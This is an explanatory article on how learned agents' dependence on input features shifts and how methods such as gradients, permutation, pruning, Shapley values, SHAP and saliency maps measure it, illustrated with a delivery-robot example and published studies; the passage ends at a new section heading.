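# How learned agents change what they base decisions on, and what this does to transparency

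## What a learned policy is and where its reasons lie

A learned agent is a program that acts in an environment according to a rule produced by training. Such programs play board games, steer robots and, in recent years, browse websites and write software for their users. Every decision depends on what the agent observes, and this dependence can change. An observation that once had little influence may gain much more. The agent may also start basing decisions on internal summaries of many observations, and people may have no name for those summaries. Anyone responsible for the agent's behaviour needs to know whether either change has happened.

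### Agents, rewards and policies

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a town. At each step it receives an observation: the distance left to the customer, the wetness of the road, the slope ahead and the charge in the battery. These quantities are the features of its situation. The robot picks an action, such as turning left, and the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward. The designers might give ten points for a delivered parcel and subtract one for every minute on the road. An episode is a single run, which starts at the depot and ends when the robot reaches the customer or its battery runs out.

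The usual formal model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. A state here is a list of feature values. Often the sensors detect only part of the state (a robot cannot see around a corner, for example), so the agent must act on that partial observation and whatever it remembers of earlier ones.

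The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. A deterministic policy names one action for each situation, while a stochastic policy gives every available action a probability. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy that earns a high return. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

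return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A value function predicts this return. The state-value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Some agents have no separate policy and take the action with the highest Q. Others train a policy alongside a value function.

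Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, shows how experience changes these forecasts. After each step the algorithm applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the robot's estimate for turning into a certain lane is 5. It turns, loses one point for the minute, and reaches a corner where its best estimate is 10. With γ at 0.9, the step suggests a value of −1 + 9 = 8. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 8 and becomes 5.3.

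A town contains too many situations for a table with one entry each, so a neural network replaces the table. The network is a long chain of simple calculations whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which may number in the thousands or billions. Training changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Because estimates for different streets share parameters, experience from one wet morning in one lane also changes the estimates for other streets. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly to make actions that led to higher returns more probable. Developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training.

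A language-model agent fits the same description, except that its inputs are mostly text rather than sensor readings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a language model plus a harness, the code that assembles the model's prompt, calls outside tools such as a web browser, and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) formalizes the agent as a policy that receives a goal and an observation, writes out reasoning, and then produces an action that depends on all three. Some of the agent's working is therefore readable, though the written reasoning may not accurately describe what drove the action. Most of the model's abilities come from training on text, but developers also train it with reinforcement learning. *The Landscape of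 Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists planning, tool use, memory and reasoning among the abilities that this can improve. The agent can also adapt while it runs, without any change to its parameters, because everything in its transcript so far shapes the next action.

### Nobody sets the dependence

Nobody specifies in this procedure how much wetness should count against distance. The designers choose the sensors, the reward, the network and the learning algorithm, but how strongly each feature affects the decision is a by-product of many small parameter adjustments, and it can surprise the people who ran the training. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a medical example from outside reinforcement learning. A model that Caruana and colleagues had trained to predict death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern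 was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and so more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern.

The training data do not determine which features a policy depends on either. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi. All of them learned from the same record of optimal driving and differed only in their random starting point. The researchers enumerated every situation that each taxi could reach and found that 82 of the 100 networks behaved identically at every step on the task of completing five trips without running out of fuel. They also ranked the ten observed features by how strongly a small change in each moved a network's output, and these rankings differed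 among the 82. Some had fuel second and the taxi's horizontal position third, and others had the reverse.

Five networks from this group then attempted a longer shift of seven trips. One still always finished, one finished 94% of the time, one finished 18% of the time, and two never finished.

The taxis in this experiment learned by imitation, whereas a reinforcement learner would have gathered its own experience. Gross and colleagues also did not show that the differences in ranking caused the failures on longer shifts. Their measure is rough, because the top item in every ranking they list is a flag that marks the end of the run, which presumably never changes while the taxi still has a decision to make. The finding that 82 networks can act alike and still differ in their sensitivities holds despite these limits. Watching an agent succeed is therefore not enough to tell what its decisions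 depend on, so someone has to measure this afterwards.

### Two changes in one robot

Suppose the delivery robot picks routes almost entirely by distance early in its training. After some weeks of skidding and late parcels, it picks them by both distance and road wetness. Given two routes of equal length, one wet and one dry, it now takes the dry one, whereas before it could have taken either. Feature importance is the degree to which a policy's output depends on a feature, by some stated measure and over some stated set of situations. The increased importance of wetness is a feature importance shift. The reasons for the robot's decisions are still things an observer could point to on the street.

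Later the robot may decide differently. Its network now computes an internal quantity that is high when a route is likely to go wrong, and the robot avoids routes where it is high. The quantity depends on wetness, but also on slope, the parcel's weight, battery charge, the time of day, and how many times the wheels have slipped since the depot. A steep, dry street with a heavy parcel and a gentle, wet one with a weak battery can produce the same value, and the robot then treats them as the same when choosing a route. An internal variable that groups different observations in this way is an abstraction. "This route will fail" is at best a rough translation of this one, because nothing in training required the quantity to match a phrase in any human language.

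The two changes can occur separately. A policy that only adds up its features can shift from relying on distance to relying on wetness without forming any abstraction. A network can start basing its decisions on an internal estimate while its overall sensitivity to each feature stays about the same. In that case, a table of feature importances would not show the change.

A network may also contain an estimate that doesn't determine what the agent does. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, ran three openly available language models as agents on maps of five by five cells. The agent saw only the four neighbouring cells, kept a record of those it had seen before, and had 24 steps to reach a goal. The researchers trained a probe, a simple model that reads a quantity from a network's internal activity, to recover how good each possible move was. They defined a good move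 as one that left a short remaining path on the part of the map seen so far. In 34% to 58% of the situations they evaluated, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the agent took a worse one. The agent made a good move despite a wrong readout in less than 2%. In a simulated web shop, the corresponding figures were about 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the value of their options but do not reliably use it. However, the probe learned from correct answers on 1,200 maps, so it may be computing the ranking itself from map information that the network stores for other purposes. The probe also succeeded when a known obstacle forced a detour and plain distance to the goal was misleading. This makes a crude shortcut unlikely, but the probe could still be computing the ranking itself. Either way, finding a "this route will fail"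 estimate inside the delivery robot would not show that the robot acts on it. Someone would have to alter the estimate and see whether the robot's choice of route changes.

### Within an episode, across training, after training

Statements that an agent "now pays attention to" some feature are ambiguous until they come with a time scale. Suppose the finished robot scores every route by a fixed rule and takes the one with the lowest cost:

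cost = distance + 2 × wetness × slope

Distance is in kilometres, wetness is 0 for a dry road and 1 for a wet one, and slope is 0 for flat and 1 for steep. Wetness makes no difference on flat streets, but on a steep street a wet road counts as much as two extra kilometres. A robot that crosses from the harbour into the hills will start to react to wetness halfway through a delivery, even though only its inputs have changed and its policy is the same.

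Many explanation methods explain single decisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) classifies explanations that identify which features affected one action in one state as feature-importance explanations. Two such explanations, taken five minutes apart, can identify different features even if the agent learned nothing in between. Similarly, an agent with memory may act differently on two identical observations because of what came before each of them, even though its parameters haven't changed.

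Training does change the parameters, so it is natural to compare checkpoints. A fair comparison tests both checkpoints in the same situations, because an agent's behaviour affects which situations it encounters. For example, a robot that has learned to avoid hills will seldom encounter a steep wet street. Wetness would then appear to matter less when averaged over the robot's recent journeys, even though the robot may be as sensitive to wet slopes as before.

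After training, the policy or the situations it encounters may change. If the owner moves the robot from a town where one street in ten is steep to a town where six in ten are, the average effect of rain on its route costs rises from 0.2 to 1.2 kilometres, although the policy is the same. If the owner installs an update or lets the robot go on learning, the policy may change too. Both cases count as a feature importance shift, so a report of one is informative only if it states whether the policy, the situations or both have changed.

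### Transparent, explained and predictable agents

The cost rule above is transparent because a person can read it and work out any decision by hand. Under Lipton's strict test, a model is transparent if someone could take its inputs and parameters and go through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. A large neural network fails this test even if its owner publishes every parameter. Lipton adds that a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree also fails, and may be harder to follow than a compact network. A weaker test requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning, but this can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes age.

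An explained agent is one that a separate method describes from outside. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) treats interpretability as a property of the model itself, and explainability as an operation that someone performs on the model afterwards using a stand-in. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) adopts this distinction and adds that an interpretable policy should also be justifiable to people who know the field. Among the papers on readable policies that Saulières collects, 54 train a policy that is readable from the start, and 34 fit a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates an opaque policy.

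When a surrogate is used to explain an opaque policy, the opaque policy still makes the decisions. Milani and colleagues point out that a reader of the surrogate sees only an approximation of that policy. They are even more worried about fluent prose explanations modelled on how people account for an action, because these can be plausible without being valid and can create unjustified trust.

An agent is predictable if people can foresee what it will do. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines predictability as a person's ability to predict correctly how behaviour already under way will continue. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is more concerned with outcomes such as success and safety. When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, the paper argues, whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than explaining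 it afterwards. Its example is six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as roads become more winding and another as fog thickens, so a formula with a single variable predicts each of these quite well. Two of the others show no simple pattern. A passenger could use such a prediction without knowing how the car's network makes its decisions.

An observer can find behaviour strange even when it is predictable. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that takes a roundabout path because its protruding arm might hit a wall. An observer who does not know about the arm finds the path strange, but can tell from the first move exactly where the robot will go because it cannot turn back. Behaviour can also seem reasonable but be unpredictable. If several routes are equally sensible, an observer cannot tell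 in advance which one the robot will take.

Explanations do not reliably help people predict what a system will do, at least in tests on simpler models that classify text and tabular data. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's output. Only two clearly helped, each under limited conditions. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, helped with tabular data. A method based on typical examples helped people predict how the output would change when the input changed. Participants' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them.

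## Measuring how much a policy depends on each feature

Every measure of feature importance compares what a policy does with what it would do if a feature were different or missing. The measures differ in how they change the feature and in which output they compare, so two of them can rank the same policy's features differently.

To compare them, suppose the delivery robot observes whether the next obstacle is near or far and whether the road is wet or dry. The two are independent, and each value is equally likely. Policy A brakes with probability 0.9 when the obstacle is near and 0.1 otherwise. Policy B brakes with probability 0.9 when the obstacle is near and the road is wet, and 0.1 otherwise. Both brake with probability 0.9 near an obstacle on a wet road, so nobody watching the robot there could tell which policy it was running.

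### Gradients

The gradient is the cheapest measure. For feature i in state s it equals

∂π(s, a) / ∂sᵢ,

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and sᵢ is the feature's value. It is the rate at which the probability changes when the feature rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Software for training neural networks computes rates of this kind anyway, so one extra pass through the network gives the gradient for every feature.

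The finished robot's route cost is distance + 2 × wetness × slope. This cost rises with distance at a rate of 1 on every street, but with wetness at a rate of 2 × slope, which is 0 on a flat street and 2 on the steepest. A gradient therefore describes one situation, and an analyst who wants a general figure has to average its size over many. Gradients also depend on units. If the designers switch from kilometres to metres and adjust the rule so that the robot drives exactly as before, the gradient for distance shrinks by a factor of a thousand. The analyst therefore has to put features on a common scale before ranking them by gradient.

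A more serious problem is that outputs saturate. Suppose a robot brakes with probability 1 / (1 + e^(d − 10)) when it is d metres from an obstacle. At 10 metres the probability is 0.5, and it falls at a rate of 0.25 per metre. At 2 metres the probability is 0.9997, and the rate is only about 0.0003 per metre. The robot brakes at 2 metres because the obstacle is close, but the gradient makes distance look irrelevant. Testing larger changes in distance would reveal the effect.

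### Permuting and masking

Permutation makes larger changes. The analyst records many situations, shuffles the values of one feature among them, leaves the other features alone and measures how far the outputs move:

importance of feature i = average over s of |π(s, a) − π(s′, a)|,

where s′ is state s with the value of feature i taken from another recorded state. Under policy A, a shuffled distance differs from the true one half the time, and the braking probability then moves by 0.8. The importance of distance is 0.4 and that of the road is 0. Under policy B each feature scores 0.2, because distance matters only on wet roads and the road matters only near obstacles.

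Masking replaces the feature with one fixed value, such as its average. For an image, the replacement might be a black or blurred patch. Masking involves no randomness, but the fixed value may be unrealistic. For example, averaging wet and dry gives a half-wet road, which the robot never encounters.

Both methods can produce impossible combinations of feature values. If the robot also had a rain sensor, shuffling its readings would pair heavy rain with dry roads in some inputs. The network was not trained on such inputs, so a large change in its output may have little to do with how it drives on real streets.

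Changing one feature at a time also misses features that can substitute for each other. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe a car at a junction where a road sign shows an arrow and a distance. One version of the car turns right if it sees either a right arrow or the figure "10 miles", and picks a direction at random if it sees neither. When the sign shows both, the car still turns right if only one of them is hidden. A test that masks one feature at a time would therefore score both at zero, although the car needs at least one of them.

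### Cutting a feature's connections

Pruning changes the network instead of its input. The first layer of a network computes quantities of the form

hⱼ = g(Wⱼ₁s₁ + Wⱼ₂s₂ + … + bⱼ),

where the W's and b's are parameters and g is a simple fixed function. To prune feature i, the analyst sets Wⱼᵢ to zero for every j. The feature can then no longer influence anything the network computes, and the analyst measures how the policy's behaviour changes.

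*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this to a policy for treating simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulation is a benchmark built from about 17,000 intensive-care patient records. Its 716 states represent clusters of similar patients, each described by 47 features such as blood pressure and organ-failure scores. At each step, the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

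COOL-MC, the software in the title, does not estimate survival from sample runs. It traces every state that the trained policy can reach, along with the probability of each transition, and then computes the exact probability of survival in the resulting model. The importance of a feature is the loss in this probability when the feature goes:

importance of feature i = P(survival) − P(survival with feature i pruned)

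The full policy reached a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in this simulation. The lowest possible is 0.633, so pruning could not have reduced the policy's survival probability by more than about 0.24. Removing the feature for how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours caused the largest drop. Gross also ran a permutation test in each state, and the same feature ranked first in 93.4% of them. He concludes that the policy may have learned a simple habit of continuing or adjusting the last dose when it should respond to the patient's condition, which could not be seen from the survival probability alone.

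The result is a good reason to examine the policy further, but it doesn't establish how the policy makes decisions. Gross notes that past doses correlate with the patient's condition in the simulation. The network may therefore be using the last dose to infer how ill the patient is. He worries that the policy would fail where that correlation doesn't hold, but he did not test this. The finding also comes from a single network. The 82 taxi networks that acted identically had different sensitivities, so another network with the same survival probability might depend on other features.

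Pruning a feature by setting all its outgoing parameters to zero has exactly the same effect as masking it with a zero in the intact network. The result therefore depends on what zero stands for. If the designers rescaled blood pressure so that its average is zero, the pruned policy treats every patient's blood pressure as average. Without rescaling, it treats every patient's blood pressure as zero.

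### Shapley values

To deal with redundancy, a measure has to consider features in combination. Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of doing this in 1953, as a method for dividing a payout fairly among people who earned it together. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ].

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every subset C of the other features, |C| is the number of features in C, and v(C) is the policy's output when only the features in C are known. If the features are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the average change in the output when feature i is revealed, across all possible orders.

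Beechey and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and winning a vote takes a simple majority. No party can win alone and any two can win together, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

Shapley proved that only this division satisfies all of the following fairness conditions. The shares add up to the difference between v with all features known and v with none known. Features that always make the same contribution get the same share, and a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing. If a policy is a mixture of two others, each feature's share is the average of its shares under those two, weighted as in the mixture.

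These conditions leave open what v(C) should be, because a trained policy has no defined behaviour when a feature is unknown. Beechey and colleagues call their framework SVERL, for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. In it, v(C) is the average output over all the states that the agent visits and that match the known values:

v(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S agrees with s on the features in C ]

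This average provably has the lowest mean squared error of any estimate of the policy's output that uses only those features.

Now take the robot near an obstacle on a wet road. With nothing known, policy A brakes with probability 0.5 on average. Knowing that the obstacle is near raises this to 0.9, and knowing that the road is wet leaves it at 0.5. With two features there are only two orders in which to reveal them, so

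φ(distance) = ½ [(0.9 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.4
φ(road) = ½ [(0.5 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.9)] = 0.

Policy B brakes with probability 0.9 in one state out of four, so its average with nothing known is 0.3. Knowing only that the obstacle is near gives 0.5, and so does knowing only that the road is wet. Then

φ(distance) = ½ [(0.5 − 0.3) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.3
φ(road) = ½ [(0.5 − 0.3) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.3.

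The two policies act identically in this state, but Policy A brakes only because the obstacle is near. Policy B brakes because the obstacle is near and the road is wet, and the two features contribute equally to its decision.

This takes a lot of computing time because each added feature doubles the number of subsets. The 47 features in the sepsis simulation have about 140 trillion subsets. Beechey and colleagues computed exact values for a version of the puzzle game Minesweeper with 16 features and about 175,000 states, and they describe this as near the feasible limit. Larger agents need approximations, such as the later method FastSVERL.

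### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

The output in the braking example was the probability of an action, which Beechey and colleagues call behaviour. They distinguish behaviour from the outcome, which is the agent's expected return, and from a prediction of that return made by the agent or an outside observer. An analyst might want to divide any of the three among the features.

Behaviour, outcome and prediction each have their own v(C). For behaviour, v(C) is the average action probability given the known features. For the outcome, it is the expected return if the agent must act on the known features alone whenever it is in state s but sees every feature in all other states. For a prediction, it is the average forecast given the known features, and the agent's behaviour does not change.

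The road-sign car shows why the results can differ. At the first junction, the sign shows a right arrow and 10 miles. The car turns right, but a left turn would have reached the destination by an equally long route. At the second junction, the sign shows a left arrow and 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second.

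| What the Shapley values divide | First junction: arrow, distance | Second junction: arrow, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Prediction (forecast of return) | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the agent turns, but the turn doesn't affect the return. The outcome values are therefore zero, even though the behaviour values are not. The prediction values are negative because the sign shows that the agent is at the junction where the expected return is below average.

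The ranking of the features can also change. Another version of the car follows the arrow and ignores the distance. If we assume that it turns at random when the arrow is hidden, the arrow gets all the credit for its behaviour. But the distance would be more useful to an observer who wants to forecast how far the car still has to go.

Outcome values and prediction values differ more sharply in noughts and crosses. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that also plays perfectly draws every game, so the expected return is zero from every position. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. The squares holding those marks have the highest outcome values, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. The prediction values are zero for every square, because the result never varies and so no square helps predict it.

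Several older studies applied Shapley values to an agent's value function. Beechey and colleagues point out that such results explain a forecast of return and shouldn't be read as reasons for the agent's actions. The sepsis study used two of these targets, measuring an outcome with its pruning test and behaviour with its permutation test. Both tests identified the same feature as most important, though they could have given different results.

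### Where a measured shift comes from

Suppose the robot keeps policy B and moves to a rainy town where the road is wet 90% of the time. Distance and road are still independent, and obstacles are still near half the time. When the obstacle is near and the road is wet, policy B still brakes with probability 0.9. But the average probability of braking when neither feature is known is now 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.46. Knowing only that the obstacle is near raises it to 0.82, because the road is probably wet. Knowing only that the road is wet gives 0.5, as before.

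φ(distance) = ½ [(0.82 − 0.46) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.38
φ(road) = ½ [(0.5 − 0.46) + (0.9 − 0.82)] = 0.06

| Features known | Policy A, wet half the time | Policy B, wet half the time | Policy B, wet 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| Distance (near) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Road (wet) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Shapley value of distance** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
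| **Shapley value of road** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The road's importance has dropped by four fifths, although the policy is the same. Only the state distribution, which is how often the agent meets each situation, has changed. Shapley values explain how a decision differs from the average one, and a wet road explains little of that difference in a town where the road is nearly always wet. Permutation scores also depend on the state distribution. In the rainy town, policy B's scores go from 0.2 for each feature to 0.36 for distance and about 0.07 for the road.

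An analyst can cause the same shift by changing the reference data, which are the situations used to fill in unknown features. If the robot still works in the first town but the analyst takes the reference data from a rainy week, the values are again 0.38 and 0.06.

The scores also depend on how a method uses its reference data. Suppose the only obstacles in town stand around a fountain that keeps the road wet, so that the road is wet exactly when an obstacle is near. Policy A ignores the road, but SVERL's definition gives distance and the road 0.2 each, because knowing that the road is wet reveals that an obstacle is near. The alternative, which Beechey and colleagues call the marginal approach, fills in each unknown feature without regard to the known ones. It gives 0.4 to distance and 0 to the road.

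Beechey and colleagues prefer their own definition because the marginal approach tests the policy on combinations of features that never occur, such as a near obstacle on a dry road in this town. They also argue that networks usually make some use of every feature, so guaranteeing a score of zero for unused features matters little. That is a fair point, but the two approaches measure different things. The marginal approach is the better way to find out whether the network reads the road sensor, as long as one checks that the artificial combinations are not causing the result. SVERL's version measures how informative the road is about the robot's action, whether or not the robot uses it.

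A measured shift in feature importance can therefore come from the policy, the state distribution, or the method's reference data. To find out whether the policy has changed, an analyst has to compare the two policies on the same states and with the same reference data. SVERL's definition averages over the states that each policy visits, so two checkpoints that visit different states get different reference data unless the analyst fixes a common set.

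Without this precaution, a real change can also go unnoticed. Suppose the robot switches from policy A in the first town to policy B in the rainy one. It no longer brakes for near obstacles on dry roads, which is dangerous for anyone who steps in front of it on a sunny day. Yet the values barely change, from 0.4 and 0 to 0.38 and 0.06.

Using a common set of reference data lets us identify the cause of a shift, but the measured size of the shift depends on which data we use. The change from A to B raises the road's value from 0 to 0.3 on data from the first town, but only from 0 to 0.06 on data from the rainy town. If the two sets of situations differ a lot, it makes sense to run the comparison on both.

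### SHAP on trained controllers

In practice, most people compute these values with SHAP, a software package that approximates Shapley values. Its general-purpose method, KernelSHAP, draws many subsets of features. For each subset, it keeps the true values of those features, fills in the others from the reference data and runs the policy. It then fits a linear formula to the results, and the coefficients are the SHAP values. This is the marginal approach, so KernelSHAP can give the policy impossible combinations of feature values.

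Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested KernelSHAP on six simulated control tasks in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In one task, the agent lands a spacecraft on the moon, and in the others it moves a jointed robot forward as fast as possible. The agents observe 8 to 27 features and control 2 to 8 motors or engines at once.

The researchers first tested how much reference data the method needs. They recorded ten episodes of each agent, reduced the record to between 1 and 100 points, and compared the resulting SHAP values with those from 1,000 points. Five points were enough to bring the error well below the natural spread of the SHAP values. With randomly chosen points, the error fell roughly with the square root of their number. Cluster centres, each representing a group of similar situations, gave smaller errors. On the moon lander, the error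 with 100 points, estimated from fitted curves, was about 0.05 standard deviations of the action for random points and about 0.01 for cluster centres. Clustering took seconds or minutes, while the SHAP calculation could take hours, so there is little reason to skip it.

This is reassuring only about sampling error, because all the reference points came from the same agent in the same environment. In the rainy-town example, using a thousand points from the wrong town would make the estimate very precise but still wrong.

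Engelhardt and colleagues then checked whether the features with high SHAP values are the ones the agent needs. They scored each feature by averaging its absolute SHAP values over many situations. The absolute value is essential because signed behaviour values average to zero over the states an agent visits, as Beechey and colleagues prove. Under policy A, for example, distance gets +0.4 when the obstacle is near and −0.4 when it is far. The researchers then hid one feature at a time from each agent by fixing it at its average, and recorded the return over 100 episodes. If SHAP importance tracks performance, hiding a more important feature should lower the return more, so the correlation between importance and return should be close to −1.

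| Task | Number of features | Correlation between importance and return |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Walker | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

The hopper is a one-legged robot that falls over easily. Hiding any of its features, even one with a low SHAP value, removed nearly all of its return. In the worst cases in other tasks, features with modest importance also turned out to keep the robot upright, and without them the ant ended up on its back. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that SHAP values are a poor guide where a small error in an action leads to a fall the agent can't recover from, and that interactions between features may also play a part.

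Part of the mismatch is expected given SVERL's distinction between behaviour, which SHAP values of the policy describe, and outcomes such as return. A feature that corrects the hopper's balance by a few per cent contributes little to the action but may determine whether the robot stays on its foot. On this reading, the hopper's SHAP values could be accurate and still be useless for deciding which sensor it can do without.

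The researchers also trained new hoppers that lacked one feature from the start, and most of them reached a return of at least about 3,000, against 3,660 for the original. The trained policy therefore needed most of the features, even though the task did not require them. Hiding several features together often ruined performance, even when hiding each one alone had done little harm. The road-sign car likewise fails when both parts of the sign disappear.

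Their last warning concerns changes within an episode. The swimmer moves by swinging two joints back and forth. In a plot of SHAP values over time, the sideways speed of its front tip has a large positive value for one joint until about the tenth step and then a large negative one. It is tempting to conclude that the feature's role has suddenly reversed. But SHAP values have to add up to the difference between the action and the average action:

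action = average action + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

SHAP values add up to the difference between the action and its baseline. When the joint swings from one side to the other, that difference changes sign, and the largest SHAP values usually have to change sign with it. The sideways speed still makes a large contribution throughout, in whichever direction the policy is driving the joint. A sharp change in SHAP values during an episode is therefore not evidence of a feature importance shift until the analyst has checked it against the action.

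### Tests of saliency maps

When an agent's input is an image, researchers usually display the importance of each pixel as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image that is brightest where the policy's output is most sensitive to the pixels. They compute some maps from gradients, and others by blurring or covering part of the image and measuring how much the output changes.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 11 papers and found 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps, all about agents playing Atari video games. In every claim, the researchers took the bright regions of the map to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. They ran a further experiment for only 3 of the claims. Some claims could not have been tested, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver in the image but "misunderstood"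 it as an enemy.

They then tested three explanations themselves. Blurring a patch creates an image the game could never produce, so they changed the game's state and let the game redraw the screen. They trained agents on two games and computed three types of saliency map for each altered state.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, and saliency maps light up around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the whole pattern of bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright region should have moved with the tunnel, but it became fainter when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Mirroring the scene did not mirror the map either, so the brightness depended at least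 partly on where the tunnel was.

The other two explanations concerned Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or by resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent's rewards changed in every case, usually because it died early, so the score did influence its behaviour. But the maps stayed much the same whether the agent did well or badly. To viewers, enemies also seemed to light up when they came close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies nearer or farther had almost no effect.

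Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can help suggest explanations but cannot establish them. The Amidar results support this well. The Breakout result is weaker evidence because the test measured the brightness of the map, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that aims at tunnels might still react differently to a tunnel on the left, since it has to move the paddle differently to reach it. All three cases also involve one kind of agent, which the researchers say they chose arbitrarily.

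In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) objected that this approach depends on people inspecting saliency maps by eye, both to form a hypothesis and to check it. They proposed automatic tests instead, and applied them to five methods that cover, blur or otherwise alter parts of the image, using agents that played four Atari games.

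Their first test replaces the network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that reflects what the network learned should change greatly. One popular method, which blurs small circles of the image, produced maps that changed too little when the output layer was randomized. A simpler method that covers patches of the image did better, so the researchers tried modified versions of the blurring method.

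Their second test starts from a completely hidden image and uncovers about 1.2% of it at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranks as most important. If the map is faithful, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. Huber and colleagues ran this test four times for each map. They hid the pixels with either black or random values, and in each case measured two quantities that the output of these agents combines: how good the situation is, and how much better one action is than the others. The methods performed quite differently on the two quantities. A map can therefore be a good guide to why the agent rates a situation highly but a poor guide to why it chose an action, much as SVERL's prediction and behaviour values can differ. The test is limited because a mostly black or scrambled screen is just as unnatural as a blurred one.

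Practice seems to have changed little. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for deep reinforcement learning agents as mainly an exploratory tool, and cites Atrey and colleagues to say that researchers rarely test their interpretations of the maps by experiment.

Nobody knows what a trained network's decisions truly depend on, so nobody can mark an explanation of them right or wrong. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, propose testing explanation methods on a complex system whose workings are completely known. They took the idea from a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor and, even with perfect data, failed to recover how the chip was organised. For their own test system, Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari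 console in software so that gradients can flow through it and it reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator exactly on all 64 supported games.

A researcher could use the rebuilt console to compute which memory cell or joystick movement a method identifies as the cause of a pixel, and compare the answer with the known program. Maier and colleagues have so far shown only a qualitative example that traces the path from the joystick to the screen. Because the console is the agent's environment and not its policy, a method that passes this test could still be wrong about a neural network, though failing it would make the method less credible.

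## How feature importance changes during training

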